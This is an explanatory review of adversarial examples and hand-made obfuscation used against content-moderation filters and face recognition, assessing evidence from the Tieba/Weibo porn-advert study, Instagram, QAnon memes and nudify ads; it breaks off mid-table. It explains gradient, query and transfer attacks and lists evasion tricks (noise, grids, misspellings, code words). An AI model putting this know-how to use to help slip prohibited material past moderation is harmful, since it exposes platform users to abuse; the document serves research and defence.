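# Adversarial examples against content moderation and face recognition: what has been used outside the laboratory

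## What adversarial examples are and what counts as evidence of their use

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an optimisation procedure has altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. People often barely notice the alteration. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that a tiny computed change to a picture could make an image-recognition network give almost any answer. Researchers had already found adversarial examples against simple email spam filters by 2004, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

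Thousands of papers have since studied adversarial examples. Content moderation, where software keeps forbidden material off a platform, and face recognition are two obvious targets, and many people have a motive to defeat them. Yet evidence that anyone outside research uses adversarial examples is scarce, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a paper by academics and security staff at companies including Meta. Judging whether an incident counts as evidence requires understanding how the attack works and using terms carefully.

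### How a gradient shows which pixels to change

A toy filter takes pictures of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each brightness by a fixed weight, adds up the results and blocks the picture if the total is above 0.

| Pixel | Weight | Brightness before | Contribution before | Change | Brightness after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
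| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | +0.1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Score | | | 0.6 | | | −0.2 |

The gradient lists the rate at which the score rises as each pixel gets brighter. For this filter, those rates are the weights 2, −3, 1 and −2. An attacker darkens the pixels with positive entries and brightens those with negative ones, so that each change lowers the score. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.8, and the filter lets the picture through. Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 alters the picture just as much but lowers the score only to 0.4, and the filter still blocks it.

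A change of 0.1 in each of four pixels is easy to see, but larger pictures allow much subtler changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the largest possible shift in the score is ε × m × n, where ε (epsilon) is the limit per pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. If the average weight is still 2 but the picture has 10,000 pixels, a change of 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, can move the score by about 78. Random noise of the same size has little effect on average, because the upward and downward pushes cancel.

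Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s and was almost as simple as the toy filter. The model got 1.6% of the digits wrong. After they changed each pixel's value by 0.25 in the direction the gradient indicated, it got 99% wrong, although people can still read such digits easily.

A deep neural network's gradient differs from picture to picture because the network is not a single weighted sum, but the procedure that trains the network also computes that gradient in one backward pass. The best-known example, from the same 2014 paper and reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after an unnoticeable change.

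Researchers usually write the attacker's problem like this. Given a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, find the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the condition on the right means that no pixel may change by more than ε. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer instead minimises the loss for that answer. The standard method takes many small steps along the gradient and, after each step, brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five pictures and reached very similar losses every time. They took this as a sign that no other gradient-based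 method would do much better. Finding an adversarial example is therefore a routine calculation for someone who has a copy of an ordinary, undefended model.

The limit ε is a poor measure of whether people will notice a change. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet it changes many pixel values a lot. A more fundamental objection is that attackers rarely need an indistinguishable change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need one, and found no compelling example. Viewers of an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match will happily put up with odd cropping. Someone on a face watchlist who wants to get past a guard needs to look like an ordinary person with an uncovered face, which leaves a lot of room for disguise. This gives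 some reason to expect cruder methods in practice, although a subtle change can still help, for instance by keeping a trick usable for longer before anyone spots it.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker can inspect the model's internals and so compute the gradient directly. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls this unrealistic against most real systems, whose owners keep the parameters secret. But Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps in which 41% of the apps that used machine learning did nothing to protect their models.

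A black-box attacker cannot look inside, and has two main ways round this.

One method is to send queries and learn from the answers. If the service returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and seeing how the score changes. In the toy example, brightening pixel 2 by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.03, which reveals the weight of −3. ZOO, which *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) lists among the best-known query-based attacks, estimates gradients in this way. If the service returns only a verdict such as "allowed" or "blocked", the attacker can still trace the boundary between the two, but each query gives less information. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per success. Sending that many is easy if the service sets no limit, but much harder if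 it restricts how often a user may ask, as the 2025 paper on transparency recommends.

The other way is transfer, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on their own model, the surrogate, and hopes that it also fools the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) singles these attacks out because they need no contact with the target. They work because different models make some of the same mistakes. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that the same altered pictures fooled networks with different numbers of layers, and even networks trained on different pictures.

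Adversarial examples are less effective when transferred to another model. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack. It correctly classified 46% of small colour photographs under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under black-box and transferred attacks.

Papers report such results as an attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that the tested model gets wrong under the conditions of the test. A "black-box" success rate means little without knowing what the attacker was given, because papers use the label for different conditions. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper that, in a single sentence, described its "black-box" attacker as having no access to the target model and as having access to it through a programming interface. In another, the "black-box" target had been trained on exactly the same data as the model that the attacker could inspect.

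### The two kinds of deployed system

The image classifier that researchers attack is only one part of a moderation system. A typical large platform first compares an upload with material that moderators have already judged, using a perceptual hash, which is a short code computed from an image so that similar images get similar codes. If the upload's code is close enough to one on the platform's list, the platform can block the upload before any classifier runs. Classifiers then score the remaining images for nudity, violence and other forbidden content.

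The platform also weighs account signals, such as how new an account is, how fast it posts and whether someone else may have taken it over. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla) describes real-time checks meant to protect users from spammers and fraudsters, many of whom control compromised accounts. Human reviewers handle uncertain cases and complaints. Details differ between companies, but an attacker generally has to get past all of these checks. In Facebook's spam defences, the content classifier is the last of several layers.

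Face recognition runs through a fixed sequence. The software

- detects a face in the picture,
- aligns it, by turning and scaling it so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard places (an alteration computed for one crop of a face may not survive another),
- computes an embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents the face,
- compares that embedding with one or more stored ones and declares a match if the similarity score is above a threshold.

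A phone or a bank compares a face with that of a single enrolled person, while a police search or a watchlist camera compares it with every face in a database.

The operator chooses the threshold. Lowering it raises the false accept rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match, while raising it turns away more genuine users. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 0.60 and that a man on a watchlist scores 0.72 against his stored photograph. If he lowers that score to 0.55, the system no longer matches him to the photograph, which is called dodging. If a stranger raises their score against the same photograph from 0.10 to 0.65, the system wrongly matches them to it, which is called impersonation. The stranger here has to change the score more than three times as much, and has to resemble one particular face to the system, whereas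 the man on the watchlist can change in any way that makes him resemble his own photograph less.

Remote identity checks usually include a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Fraudsters can get around it in two ways. In a presentation attack, they show the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a screen. In an injection attack, they bypass the camera and feed a false image or video straight to the software. In photo cloaking, by contrast, people alter their own photographs before posting them so that face recognition cannot match them later.

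### Three different things under one word

Writers use "adversarial" for at least three activities, and much of the apparent evidence for real-world adversarial examples comes from mixing them.

A computed adversarial example comes from a procedure like the one above, which uses a gradient, query results or a surrogate model to find the change. Obfuscation is a visible change, such as noise, blur, stickers or a misspelling, that a person chooses by hand to defeat a filter while keeping the content understandable to people. It also exploits a model's weaknesses, but through guesswork and experience. A third kind of deception does not exploit the model's weaknesses. If a fraudster holds up a stolen photograph of the victim and the software matches it to the victim's driving licence, the recognition model is correct, because the photograph does show the victim. The liveness check has failed,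 and a recognition model fully resistant to adversarial examples would have produced the same match.

The US taxonomy shows how easily the three can be confused. Under "adversarial evasion attacks" on face recognition, Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. The attempts they list used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people, none of which requires computing an adversarial example.

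The paper also discusses a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The paper reports that researchers found 100 "adversarial examples" among the cases the detector was uncertain about, but that the attackers had used no optimisation. These examples fit the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues adopt, which covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, but they are little evidence of whether the laboratory technique has spread.

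The phishing study, by Apruzzese and colleagues, shows how hard the distinction is to draw in practice. They went through 4,600 screenshots that the detector could not classify confidently in July 2022, and stopped once they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were an altered company name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). The researchers thought the attackers probably hadn't used gradient methods, but they could not rule them out. They wrote that proving how somebody made a particular sample is "extremely difficult", and that being certain would require asking the attacker.

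Without a confession, the attacker's software would be good evidence that they used adversarial examples, and forensic analysis of the images may one day help. Where a plain blur or crop would explain the result, hand-made obfuscation is more likely because it takes less effort, but this is still a guess.

### Four grades of evidence

Attacks fall into four grades according to how far anyone has shown them to work outside controlled conditions. These grades are separate from how the attacker made the input.

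1. A test on a research model. Researchers choose the model, the pictures and the limit on changes, and measure a success rate. The 99% error on handwritten digits belongs here. It establishes that a weakness exists in that model.
2. A test on a commercial service. Researchers send altered inputs to a product that paying customers use. Vassilev and colleagues mention a team that evaded the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by studying a copycat model that the team had trained itself. They class this as a demonstration that led to no attacks in the wild.
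3. Use by the public or by criminals. Somebody with their own purposes has tried the method on a working system. The phishing pages qualify, though they reveal little about how often the tricks succeed, since the researchers saw only pages that the detector had already found doubtful.
4. Use with measured harm. A court, a company or an independent investigator has tied the method to a loss, a number of victims or some other countable result.

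An incident can have a high evidence grade without involving an adversarial example. For example, US federal prosecutors say a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of an unemployment-fraud scheme worth $2.5 million. Vassilev and colleagues also list the case among real-world evasion attacks, although a wig is an ordinary disguise.

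## Obfuscated pornographic adverts on Baidu Tieba and Weibo

Baidu Tieba, a forum site owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, ban explicit images. People who sell pornographic videos, sex apps and online gambling post them anyway to attract customers. They add noise to the pictures, blur them or cover parts of them to get past the filters, and print contact details on top. In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected more than 4,000 such adverts, checked them for computed adversarial examples and found none.

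The researchers call the pictures "adversarial promotional porn images" but distinguish them from adversarial examples. The changes are plainly visible, so this is obfuscation. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of absence than a lack of reports, but how much stronger depends on what the researchers could have found.

### How the researchers found the adverts

From 15 March to 15 July 2018, the researchers' software repeatedly checked the 150 latest posts in each of Tieba's 63 most active forums to collect images before moderators removed them. It gathered 3,813,888 different images. Spammers on Weibo prefer to post in the comments under popular accounts, so the software collected another 228,810 images from such comments between 1 July and 25 August, bringing the total to about 4.04 million.

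To sort them, the team built a tool called Malèna. It relies on the adverts containing contact details and enough recognisable nudity to interest a viewer, neither of which an advertiser can give up. It works in four steps.

1. It looks for text or a QR code in the image and discards the image if it finds neither. The researchers had first collected 250 adverts by hand, and every one carried contact details.
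2. A neural network finds each person in the image and traces their outline. The software then cuts out that region, so that noise elsewhere in the picture matters less.
3. A second network judges whether each cut-out person is explicit. The researchers trained it on about 85,000 pornographic pictures and 102,000 others, including many of athletes, whose clothing also leaves a lot of skin bare. One explicit region is enough for the image to go forward.
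4. The software runs the whole image through four public detectors: Google's Cloud Vision, Baidu's AipImageCensor, Clarifai's NSFW service and Yahoo's Open NSFW, a model that anyone can download. If at least one of them misses the image, Malèna counts it as an obfuscated advert.

The team tested Malèna on 500 hand-labelled images, half of them obfuscated adverts. It flagged 233 images, of which 212 were adverts. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were correct, was 91%, and its recall, the share of all the adverts that it found, was 85%. In 26 of the 38 misses, it did not detect the text. The 21 false alarms included comics, athletes and close-ups of hands and feet.

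The 91% does not apply to the full collection, where adverts are far rarer than in the test set, half of which was adverts. Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 ordinary test images. At that rate it would have raised about 340,000 false alarms among four million images, yet the study reports only 4,353 adverts in all. Either the ordinary test images were unusually hard, or somebody removed false alarms by hand. Yuan and colleagues call the adverts "confirmed" in one place and say in another that the tool detected them automatically. They later looked through all 4,353, so they would probably have noticed if most were ordinary images.

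### What the advertisers did to the pictures

Of the 4,353 adverts, 3,395 came from Tieba and 958 from Weibo. The researchers sorted the alterations into seven types.

| Obfuscation | Adverts | Share of 4,353 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2,130 | 49% |
| Covering parts of the body | 1,517 | 35% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 25% |
| Blur | 829 | 19% |
| Colour change | 160 | 4% |
| Texture laid over the picture | 132 | 3% |
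| Transparency and overlay | 46 | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because advertisers combined methods. The study counts 816 adverts with at least three types of alteration, which does not fit the table. Those 816 would account for at least 2,448 of the 5,897 entries, leaving at most 3,449 for the other 3,537 adverts, so at least 88 adverts would have none of the seven alterations. This may be a counting error. If it is not, pictures that got past a detector without any visible alteration are an obvious place to look for adversarial examples, although detectors also miss some unaltered pictures.

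None of these methods requires any knowledge of the model under attack. To test them, the researchers applied five of the seven types, at four strengths each, to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and ran the results through Google's and Yahoo's detectors. With suitable settings, all five made both detectors perform much worse. The researchers could inspect the internals of Yahoo's model, and they saw that it did worse because its first layer picks out edges and the alterations had made those edges much poorer.

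Advertisers who could get this far with ordinary image-editing effects had little reason to compute adversarial perturbations. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues at Google similarly regard drastic alterations as more common than small computed ones.

The advertisers also disguised the contact details. ZBar, a widely available code reader, could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes on the adverts, but the popular Chinese messaging app WeChat could. This suggests that the advertisers, or whoever supplied them, had tested the codes on different software.

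### Why the detection rates look so low

The four detectors did badly on the collected adverts.

| Detector | Adverts detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Open NSFW | 1,728 | 39.7% |
| Baidu AipImageCensor | 1,546 | 35.5% |
| Google Cloud Vision | 1,310 | 30.1% |
| Clarifai NSFW | 1,242 | 28.5% |

All four missed 35.6% of the adverts, or about 1,550 images.

Google's detector missed 70% of the images in the table, not 70% of all obfuscated pornography, because Malèna keeps an image only if at least one of the four detectors missed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that advertisers post 10,000 obfuscated images and all four detectors recognise 8,000 of them. Malèna discards those 8,000. If Google's detector catches 600 of the remaining 2,000, its detection rate in the study is 30%, although it has caught 8,600 of the 10,000 images, or 86%. The true rates can't be calculated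 without the number of images that all four detectors caught.

For a rough comparison, Google's detector flagged 98.5% of 1,000 unaltered pornographic pictures in a laboratory test reported in *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026). That test used a later version of the service, and simple alterations still got some of the pictures past it.

Two other selection effects bias the rates in opposite directions. The researchers never saw any pictures that Tieba or Weibo blocked at upload, which makes detectors in general look worse than they are. The study also leaves out adverts that were too heavily disguised for Malèna to detect, which probably makes the public detectors look better than they are, because those adverts would probably have fooled them as well.

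It is also unclear which filter the advertisers had beaten, because the researchers ran the four detectors on pictures that were already online. Baidu's detector flagged 1,546 pictures, and at least 588 of them came from Tieba, even if every Weibo advert was among those flagged. Baidu's own forum was therefore showing hundreds of pictures that its commercial detector classified as pornographic. Perhaps Tieba used a different filter or a more lenient threshold, or checked images only after publication. The adverts are good evidence that criminals use obfuscation on working platforms, the third of the four grades of evidence, but weaker evidence that obfuscation kept each picture online.

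### One campaign and the fate of the accounts

The researchers grouped adverts that shared contact details or the same explicit picture, and found 19 campaigns with more than ten images each. The largest had 1,325 adverts. Between 16 April and 15 July 2018, the last day of the Tieba collection, 1,314 accounts posted them under 1,515 posts in 50 forums. Every advert carried a QR code, and the codes led to at least seven sex apps. At least 1,238 of the adverts were variants of one picture, with different combinations of noise, blur, covering, transparency and grey tones.

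This looks like someone applying ready-made effects in bulk. Producing many variants would also help the images evade perceptual hashing, though it is a guess that this was a motive.

By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted adverts (89%), so getting a picture past a filter did not protect most accounts there for long. On Weibo, 399 of 472 accounts (85%) were still live, but Weibo had had much less time to act. The Weibo collection had ended only five days before the check, compared with more than six weeks for Tieba, so these figures do not show that Weibo's moderation was laxer.

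Of the advertising accounts still live, the researchers identified 166 on Tieba and 211 on Weibo as ordinary users' accounts that criminals had taken over. The Weibo owners had typically posted nothing for months or years before criminals began using their accounts to post adverts in the comments on popular posts. Advertisers who use stolen accounts get around the account checks as well as the image filter, and a better way to alter pictures would help them only with the filter.

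That figure of 377 stolen accounts conflicts with the introduction to the same paper, which gives 1,676. It is the largest of several discrepancies:

- The abstract has 4,042,690 images and the main text 4,042,698.
- The printed detection rate for Google is 30.9%, but 1,310 of 4,353 is 30.1%.
- The 816 adverts with three or more alterations appear as 19.8% of the total instead of 18.7%.
- One passage counts 612 distinct contact details, while the itemised figures add up to 663.
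- The conference slides of Yuan and colleagues give "4,353/6,163" adverts without explanation, and 6,163 happens to be the number of posts on which adverts appeared.

Apart from the number of stolen accounts, these are small, and none of them affects the search for adversarial examples.

### The search for computed adversarial examples

The researchers searched all the adverts for good-quality pictures that had almost no visible change and had got past all four detectors. They found none, and none among images without promotional text or codes either.

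One possible explanation is that Malèna cannot detect adversarial examples, in which case the researchers would never have seen them. To test this, the team made 200 of them against Yahoo's downloadable model using the C&W attack (named after its inventors, Carlini and Wagner), a white-box method that searches for the smallest change that will fool a model. Yahoo's model classified all 200 as harmless, but Malèna detected 196. Allowing for chance in a sample of 200, its true detection rate for such images is probably at least 95%. This makes sense because Malèna uses a different network and analyses cut-out images of people, so a change computed for the whole picture in Yahoo's model may well have no effect. Yuan and colleagues concluded that criminals probably still relied on a fixed set of obfuscations and did not use gradient descent.

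Finding none in a sample does not prove that none exist, but it limits how common they can be. Let *p* be the share of adversarial examples among all adverts of the kind that Malèna reports. If each advert is an independent draw, the chance of seeing none in 4,353 is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 4,353 times. The usual upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

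$$(1-p)^{4353} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/4353} \approx \frac{3}{4353} \approx 0.07\%$$

If more than about one in 1,450 adverts had been adversarial examples, a sample of this size would have had a greater than 95% chance of containing at least one.

This bound is too strict, partly because the researchers counted a picture only if it had got past all four detectors, and only about 1,550 adverts had. Using that number in the formula raises the bound to 0.19%.

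That condition also excludes the most likely kind of adversarial example. An advertiser who wanted to compute one would naturally start from Yahoo's model, because it was free to download and open to inspection. But the resulting image might not have fooled Google's, Baidu's or Clarifai's detector, in which case the search would have missed it. The researchers built their 200 control images against Yahoo's model alone. The paper gives only the results from Yahoo's model for these images, so it is unclear how many would have met the condition applied to the real adverts. The control shows that Malèna would have collected such images, but not that the researchers would have recognised them afterwards.

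The team judged by eye and looked for changes that were almost invisible, so the bound applies only to subtle adversarial examples. An advertiser who ran an optimisation procedure with a generous limit on changes to the picture would produce visible noise, and the researchers would have filed the result under "noise". Visible noise appeared in 2,130 of the adverts. Telling optimised noise from plain noise would take a further test, for example whether random noise of the same strength fools the same detectors equally well. Plain noise is the likelier explanation for most of the 2,130, since the experiment with 250 ordinary pictures showed that it works.

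The adverts are not independent draws either. The three largest campaigns account for 2,458 of the 4,353 adverts, and whoever ran the largest presumably chose one way of altering pictures and used it over a thousand times. For estimating the share of advertisers who used adversarial examples, the sample size is therefore closer to 19, the number of campaigns, and the same formula gives an upper bound of about 15%. Even that bound assumes the 19 are a random sample of all such campaigns, when they come from two Chinese sites during a few months of 2018.

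The 0.07% figure is much more precise than the evidence allows. The study still gives good reason to think that the large advertising campaigns on these two sites did not depend on subtle adversarial examples that fool many detectors at once. But it cannot rule out that a few advertisers used cruder computed changes, or changes aimed at a single filter.

### Later measurements

No later study appears to have repeated this search, on these sites or elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues also made a small check on Twitter and found six obfuscated adverts among 80,000 images from popular tweets, or about one in 13,000, compared with about one in 1,100 on Tieba. They attributed the difference to stricter censorship in China, which gives advertisers there more reason to disguise their pictures.

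The closest later measurement also concerns Twitter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter*, searched the site from November 2022 to April 2023 and found 12.4 million posts promoting illicit goods or services, about 70% of them for pornography or sexual services. Their classifier reads only text, so the count does not measure the use of altered images. A version that also read the attached pictures did no better overall and needed more computing resources.

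The researchers read 500 posts from each category by hand to see how sellers avoided moderation. They describe three tactics: using popular but irrelevant hashtags, using slang, and putting the message outside the main text, such as in a picture, username or poll options. Altered pictures are not among the three, which is weak evidence that image obfuscation was not a leading tactic on Twitter, since the team was not specifically looking for it.

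What happened to those posts also suggests that the image filter was not the main obstacle. When Wang and colleagues revisited samples of the posts in April 2023, about 95% of those from early March were still up, but only about 22% of those from late October. Of the missing posts, 92% were gone because Twitter had suspended the whole account. Suspended accounts had an average of 87 such posts in the data, compared with three for surviving accounts. Posting less seems to have protected sellers, although the study cannot separate this from other differences between the accounts.

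Later studies have collected real material for different purposes. *Moderating Illicit Online Image Promotion for Unsafe User Generated Content Games* (2024) gathered 2,924 sexual or violent pictures that game creators had used to promote their games, and built a detector for them. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) is more like the Tieba collection, because it starts from 5,002 real items that evaded moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. However, these items are texts, and they use tricks a person can carry out by hand, such as swapping in words that sound alike, splitting characters into parts and inserting symbols. The collection also has the same selection effect as the Tieba adverts, since it contains only successful attempts.

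Email spammers have long put their messages into pictures to get around text filters, and they alter the pictures so that software cannot read the words. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers* (2021) reports no known case of spammers using computed perturbations, but calls it "highly likely" that they would do so in the near future. The Twitter study and the later collections report no such case, but none of them examined pictures in a way that would have revealed one.

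## Patterned photos, disguised words and undisguised adverts on social media

On Facebook and Instagram, people have laid dots over nude photographs, distorted the lettering in memes and replaced words with emoji to get past automated moderation. All of this looks like obfuscation, and nobody has shown that any of it involved a computed adversarial example. Advertisers have also got explicit pictures onto both platforms without disguising them, so it is unclear how much a cleverer disguise would help.

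### Dots and grids on Instagram

In 2019, Instagram users could get nude photographs past Facebook's filter by laying dots or a grid over the skin. When Facebook, which owns Instagram, noticed, the users switched to other shapes and patterns. This account comes from The Hustle's *Facebook's plan to crack down on porn*, a short newsletter item about a team Facebook set up to find weaknesses in its own AI systems.

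Dots might work because the filter learned from example pictures, few of which would have shown skin with a grid over it. A grid also adds many edges unrelated to the body underneath, and poor edges misled Yahoo's detector in the Tieba study. Facebook's filter may have failed for a similar reason, though the newsletter does not explain the cause.

The usual remedy is to add pictures with the new pattern to the training set and retrain the model. In WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI*, Carl Vondrick, a computer scientist at Columbia University, estimated that this takes anywhere from a few minutes to a few weeks, and he expected an arms race. Users have less work to do in that race, because a model that has learned to ignore dots may still fail on stripes, which take seconds to draw.

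Someone who posts a photograph, sees it disappear and tries another pattern is doing by hand roughly what a query-based attack does by program. But the program uses the platform's earlier responses to calculate the next change, while the user guesses and copies whatever has worked for other people.

Facebook's reaction is fair evidence that some patterned photographs got through, so the episode is in the third of the four grades, use by the public on a working system. The newsletter does not give the number of people who tried it or the share of their pictures that stayed up, and the users who attracted attention were probably the ones who succeeded.

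Getting past the software may also have protected pictures less than it seems. Instagram explains that its models remove some content themselves, reduce the distribution of some, and send other items to human reviewers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the filter removes pictures that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a reviewer. A grid that lowers a picture's score from 0.95 to 0.7 avoids automatic removal, but the reviewer will still see a naked body with lines on it. The pattern has to lower the score below 0.5 to avoid human review, and even then another user may report the picture.

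### A fake profile with white dots

A better candidate for a computed adversarial example turned up in 2018. Engineers at ZeroFOX, a security start-up, found a fake social-media profile of a well-known public figure, with tiny white dots across the face in the profile photograph. They believed, but weren't certain, that somebody had altered the picture to fool the kind of filter that flags celebrity impostors while still looking normal to people, according to a June 2019 *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Business Standard.

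If that filter compares faces, the trick would be dodging. But the article does not say whether any filter had missed the photograph, or whether the engineers tested the dots. They could have compared them with random dots, as one might with the noise on the Tieba adverts. This would have been fairly simple, because photographs of famous people are easy to find and subtracting the original might have recovered the exact change. Without such a test, a ready-made photo effect explains the picture just as well.

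The rest of the article offers no stronger evidence. An unnamed technology executive said that groups of attackers were launching "probing attacks" on social-media filters, but the article describes no particular incident. A Facebook spokesman said the company knew of users who tried to trick its image recognition, often to sell drugs or guns, and that most of their approaches were rudimentary. Facebook was much better placed than outsiders to know this, although by its own account some approaches may have been more sophisticated.

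Wieland Brendel, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Tübingen, had already put together a free collection of code for adversarial attacks, and he accepted that anyone could in principle use it against social-media filters. Documented cases still remained rare, more likely because attackers did not need the code or because it worked poorly against systems they could not inspect than because they lacked tools.

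### QAnon and Facebook's text reader

In 2018, Facebook published details of Rosetta, a system that reads the words in pictures and videos. Facebook used it to help find memes that broke its hate-speech rules and images that spread hoaxes fact-checkers had already debunked. It ran on about a billion public images and videos a day. "Q", the anonymous figure behind the QAnon conspiracy theory, posted links to news articles about the system, and followers began making memes and videos they hoped it could not read.

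Rosetta first finds the words in an image, then passes them to a neural network that reads them. The followers used obscured fonts, crooked text and backwards writing, all of which target the first step. Words that Rosetta fails to find never reach the network, so a better network would not help.

The idea behind the QAnon memes was sound. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found that changing a picture's colours or orientation could get it past the image filter of the Chinese app WeChat, because the filter no longer detected any text. But that was a researchers' test on a different company's system, and nobody has shown that the memes worked on Facebook. WIRED wrote at the time that it was unclear whether the tactics would work or how seriously anyone had tested them, and Daily Dot later described them only as an attempt. Many of the memes first came to light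 on 8chan, an anonymous forum outside Facebook's control, so it is uncertain how many anyone uploaded to Facebook, and the episode barely qualifies as use on a working system.

A distorted meme that stayed up would not have shown evasion either, because memes that break no rule stay up whether or not Rosetta can read them, and the large removals of QAnon material came only in 2020. Showing evasion would have required posting altered and unaltered copies of the same forbidden meme from comparable accounts and checking whether the altered ones lasted longer.

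The same problem affects what happened later. By October 2020, Facebook had removed around 1,700 pages, 5,600 groups and 18,700 Instagram accounts. First Draft's *How QAnon content endures on social media through visuals and code words* reports that QAnon material carried on in memes, screenshots and videos. Some of it may have survived because software could not read it. But even a screenshot with undistorted lettering escapes a hashtag restriction, which was one of the measures Facebook had promised.

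The episode does show that publicity can prompt people to try to evade a system. QAnon followers were apparently not trying to get around Rosetta before Facebook described it, and platforms often cite this risk as a reason to keep their methods secret. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies content moderation, argued in reply that designers learn from attacks where a system is weak, and that a system nobody challenges may fail when it matters most. There is no sign that the memes got through, so it is hard to say that openness harmed Facebook here.

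### Disguised words

People disguised words to get around filters long before Rosetta. Gillespie mentions users of file-sharing networks who spelled a singer's name "Britney Speers" to avoid the record companies' lawyers. A misspelling like this works because software that searches for the exact spelling misses it, while people still recognise the name.

Code words, by contrast, depend on a convention among people, so calculating a change to the input would be of no use. Hearing (2022) reported in *Facebook groups are using the carrot emoji to hide anti-vax content* that anti-vaccine groups used the emoji to keep their posts from moderators. The software can recognise the emoji but not the meaning the group has agreed on. The trick stops working once moderators learn the code, which the article's headline made public. The slang that Wang and colleagues found in Twitter posts selling illicit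 goods is also a code of this kind.

Misspellings come closer to adversarial examples. Suppose a simple filter adds up a weight for each word and blocks any post that scores above 0.8. "Buy" counts 0.2 and "pills" counts 0.9, so "buy pills" scores 1.1 and the filter blocks it. If the seller writes "p1lls", which the filter has no weight for, the score falls to 0.2 and the post goes through. A program could reach the same result by deleting each word in turn to find that removing "pills" lowers the score most, then trying different spellings of that word until the post passed.

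A seller could arrive at "p1lls" by hand or by computation, and the finished text doesn't show which. A computed change to an image can be spread across thousands of brightness adjustments too small to notice, but the smallest possible change to a text is one character, which a reader can see. Computed attacks are therefore even harder to rule out in text than in pictures. The text alone can show only that somebody altered it, probably by hand.

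Modern filters break text into fragments and process them in context, rather than simply looking words up in a list. Their training data includes many common misspellings, but simple edits can still defeat them. The 2026 paper *Old Tricks, New Models* cites studies from 2018 and 2026 in which typos and changes to the text's appearance got past deployed moderation systems. This suggests that the weakness has outlasted several generations of models.

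Those studies are researchers' tests, so they provide only the second grade of evidence. Better evidence of real use comes from the Chinese platforms behind *EvoHarmBench*, where users reported thousands of disguised posts that the filters had missed. Evasion by ordinary people is therefore easiest to document in text, and a person can carry out the documented methods with a keyboard.

### Adverts that nobody disguised

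A "nudify" app turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude picture or sexual video. Meta, Facebook's parent company, bans adverts for these apps, and in June 2025 it announced new technology to detect them. Journalists and researchers have since continued to find such adverts in Meta's public ad library.

The investigative publication Indicator has counted at least 11,336 adverts for nudify websites since February 2026, and says they reached millions of users. It had made two smaller counts in the months after Meta's announcement, one with the American Sunlight Project, a research group. The Tech Transparency Project published two further investigations, *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* in July 2026 and *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* in September. Most of the adverts in the September report showed an AI-altered photograph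 of a child.

| Investigation | Adverts found | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator with the American Sunlight Project, from June 2025 | 4,215 for 15 nudify services | Deleted many unprompted, but 163 were still running shortly before publication |
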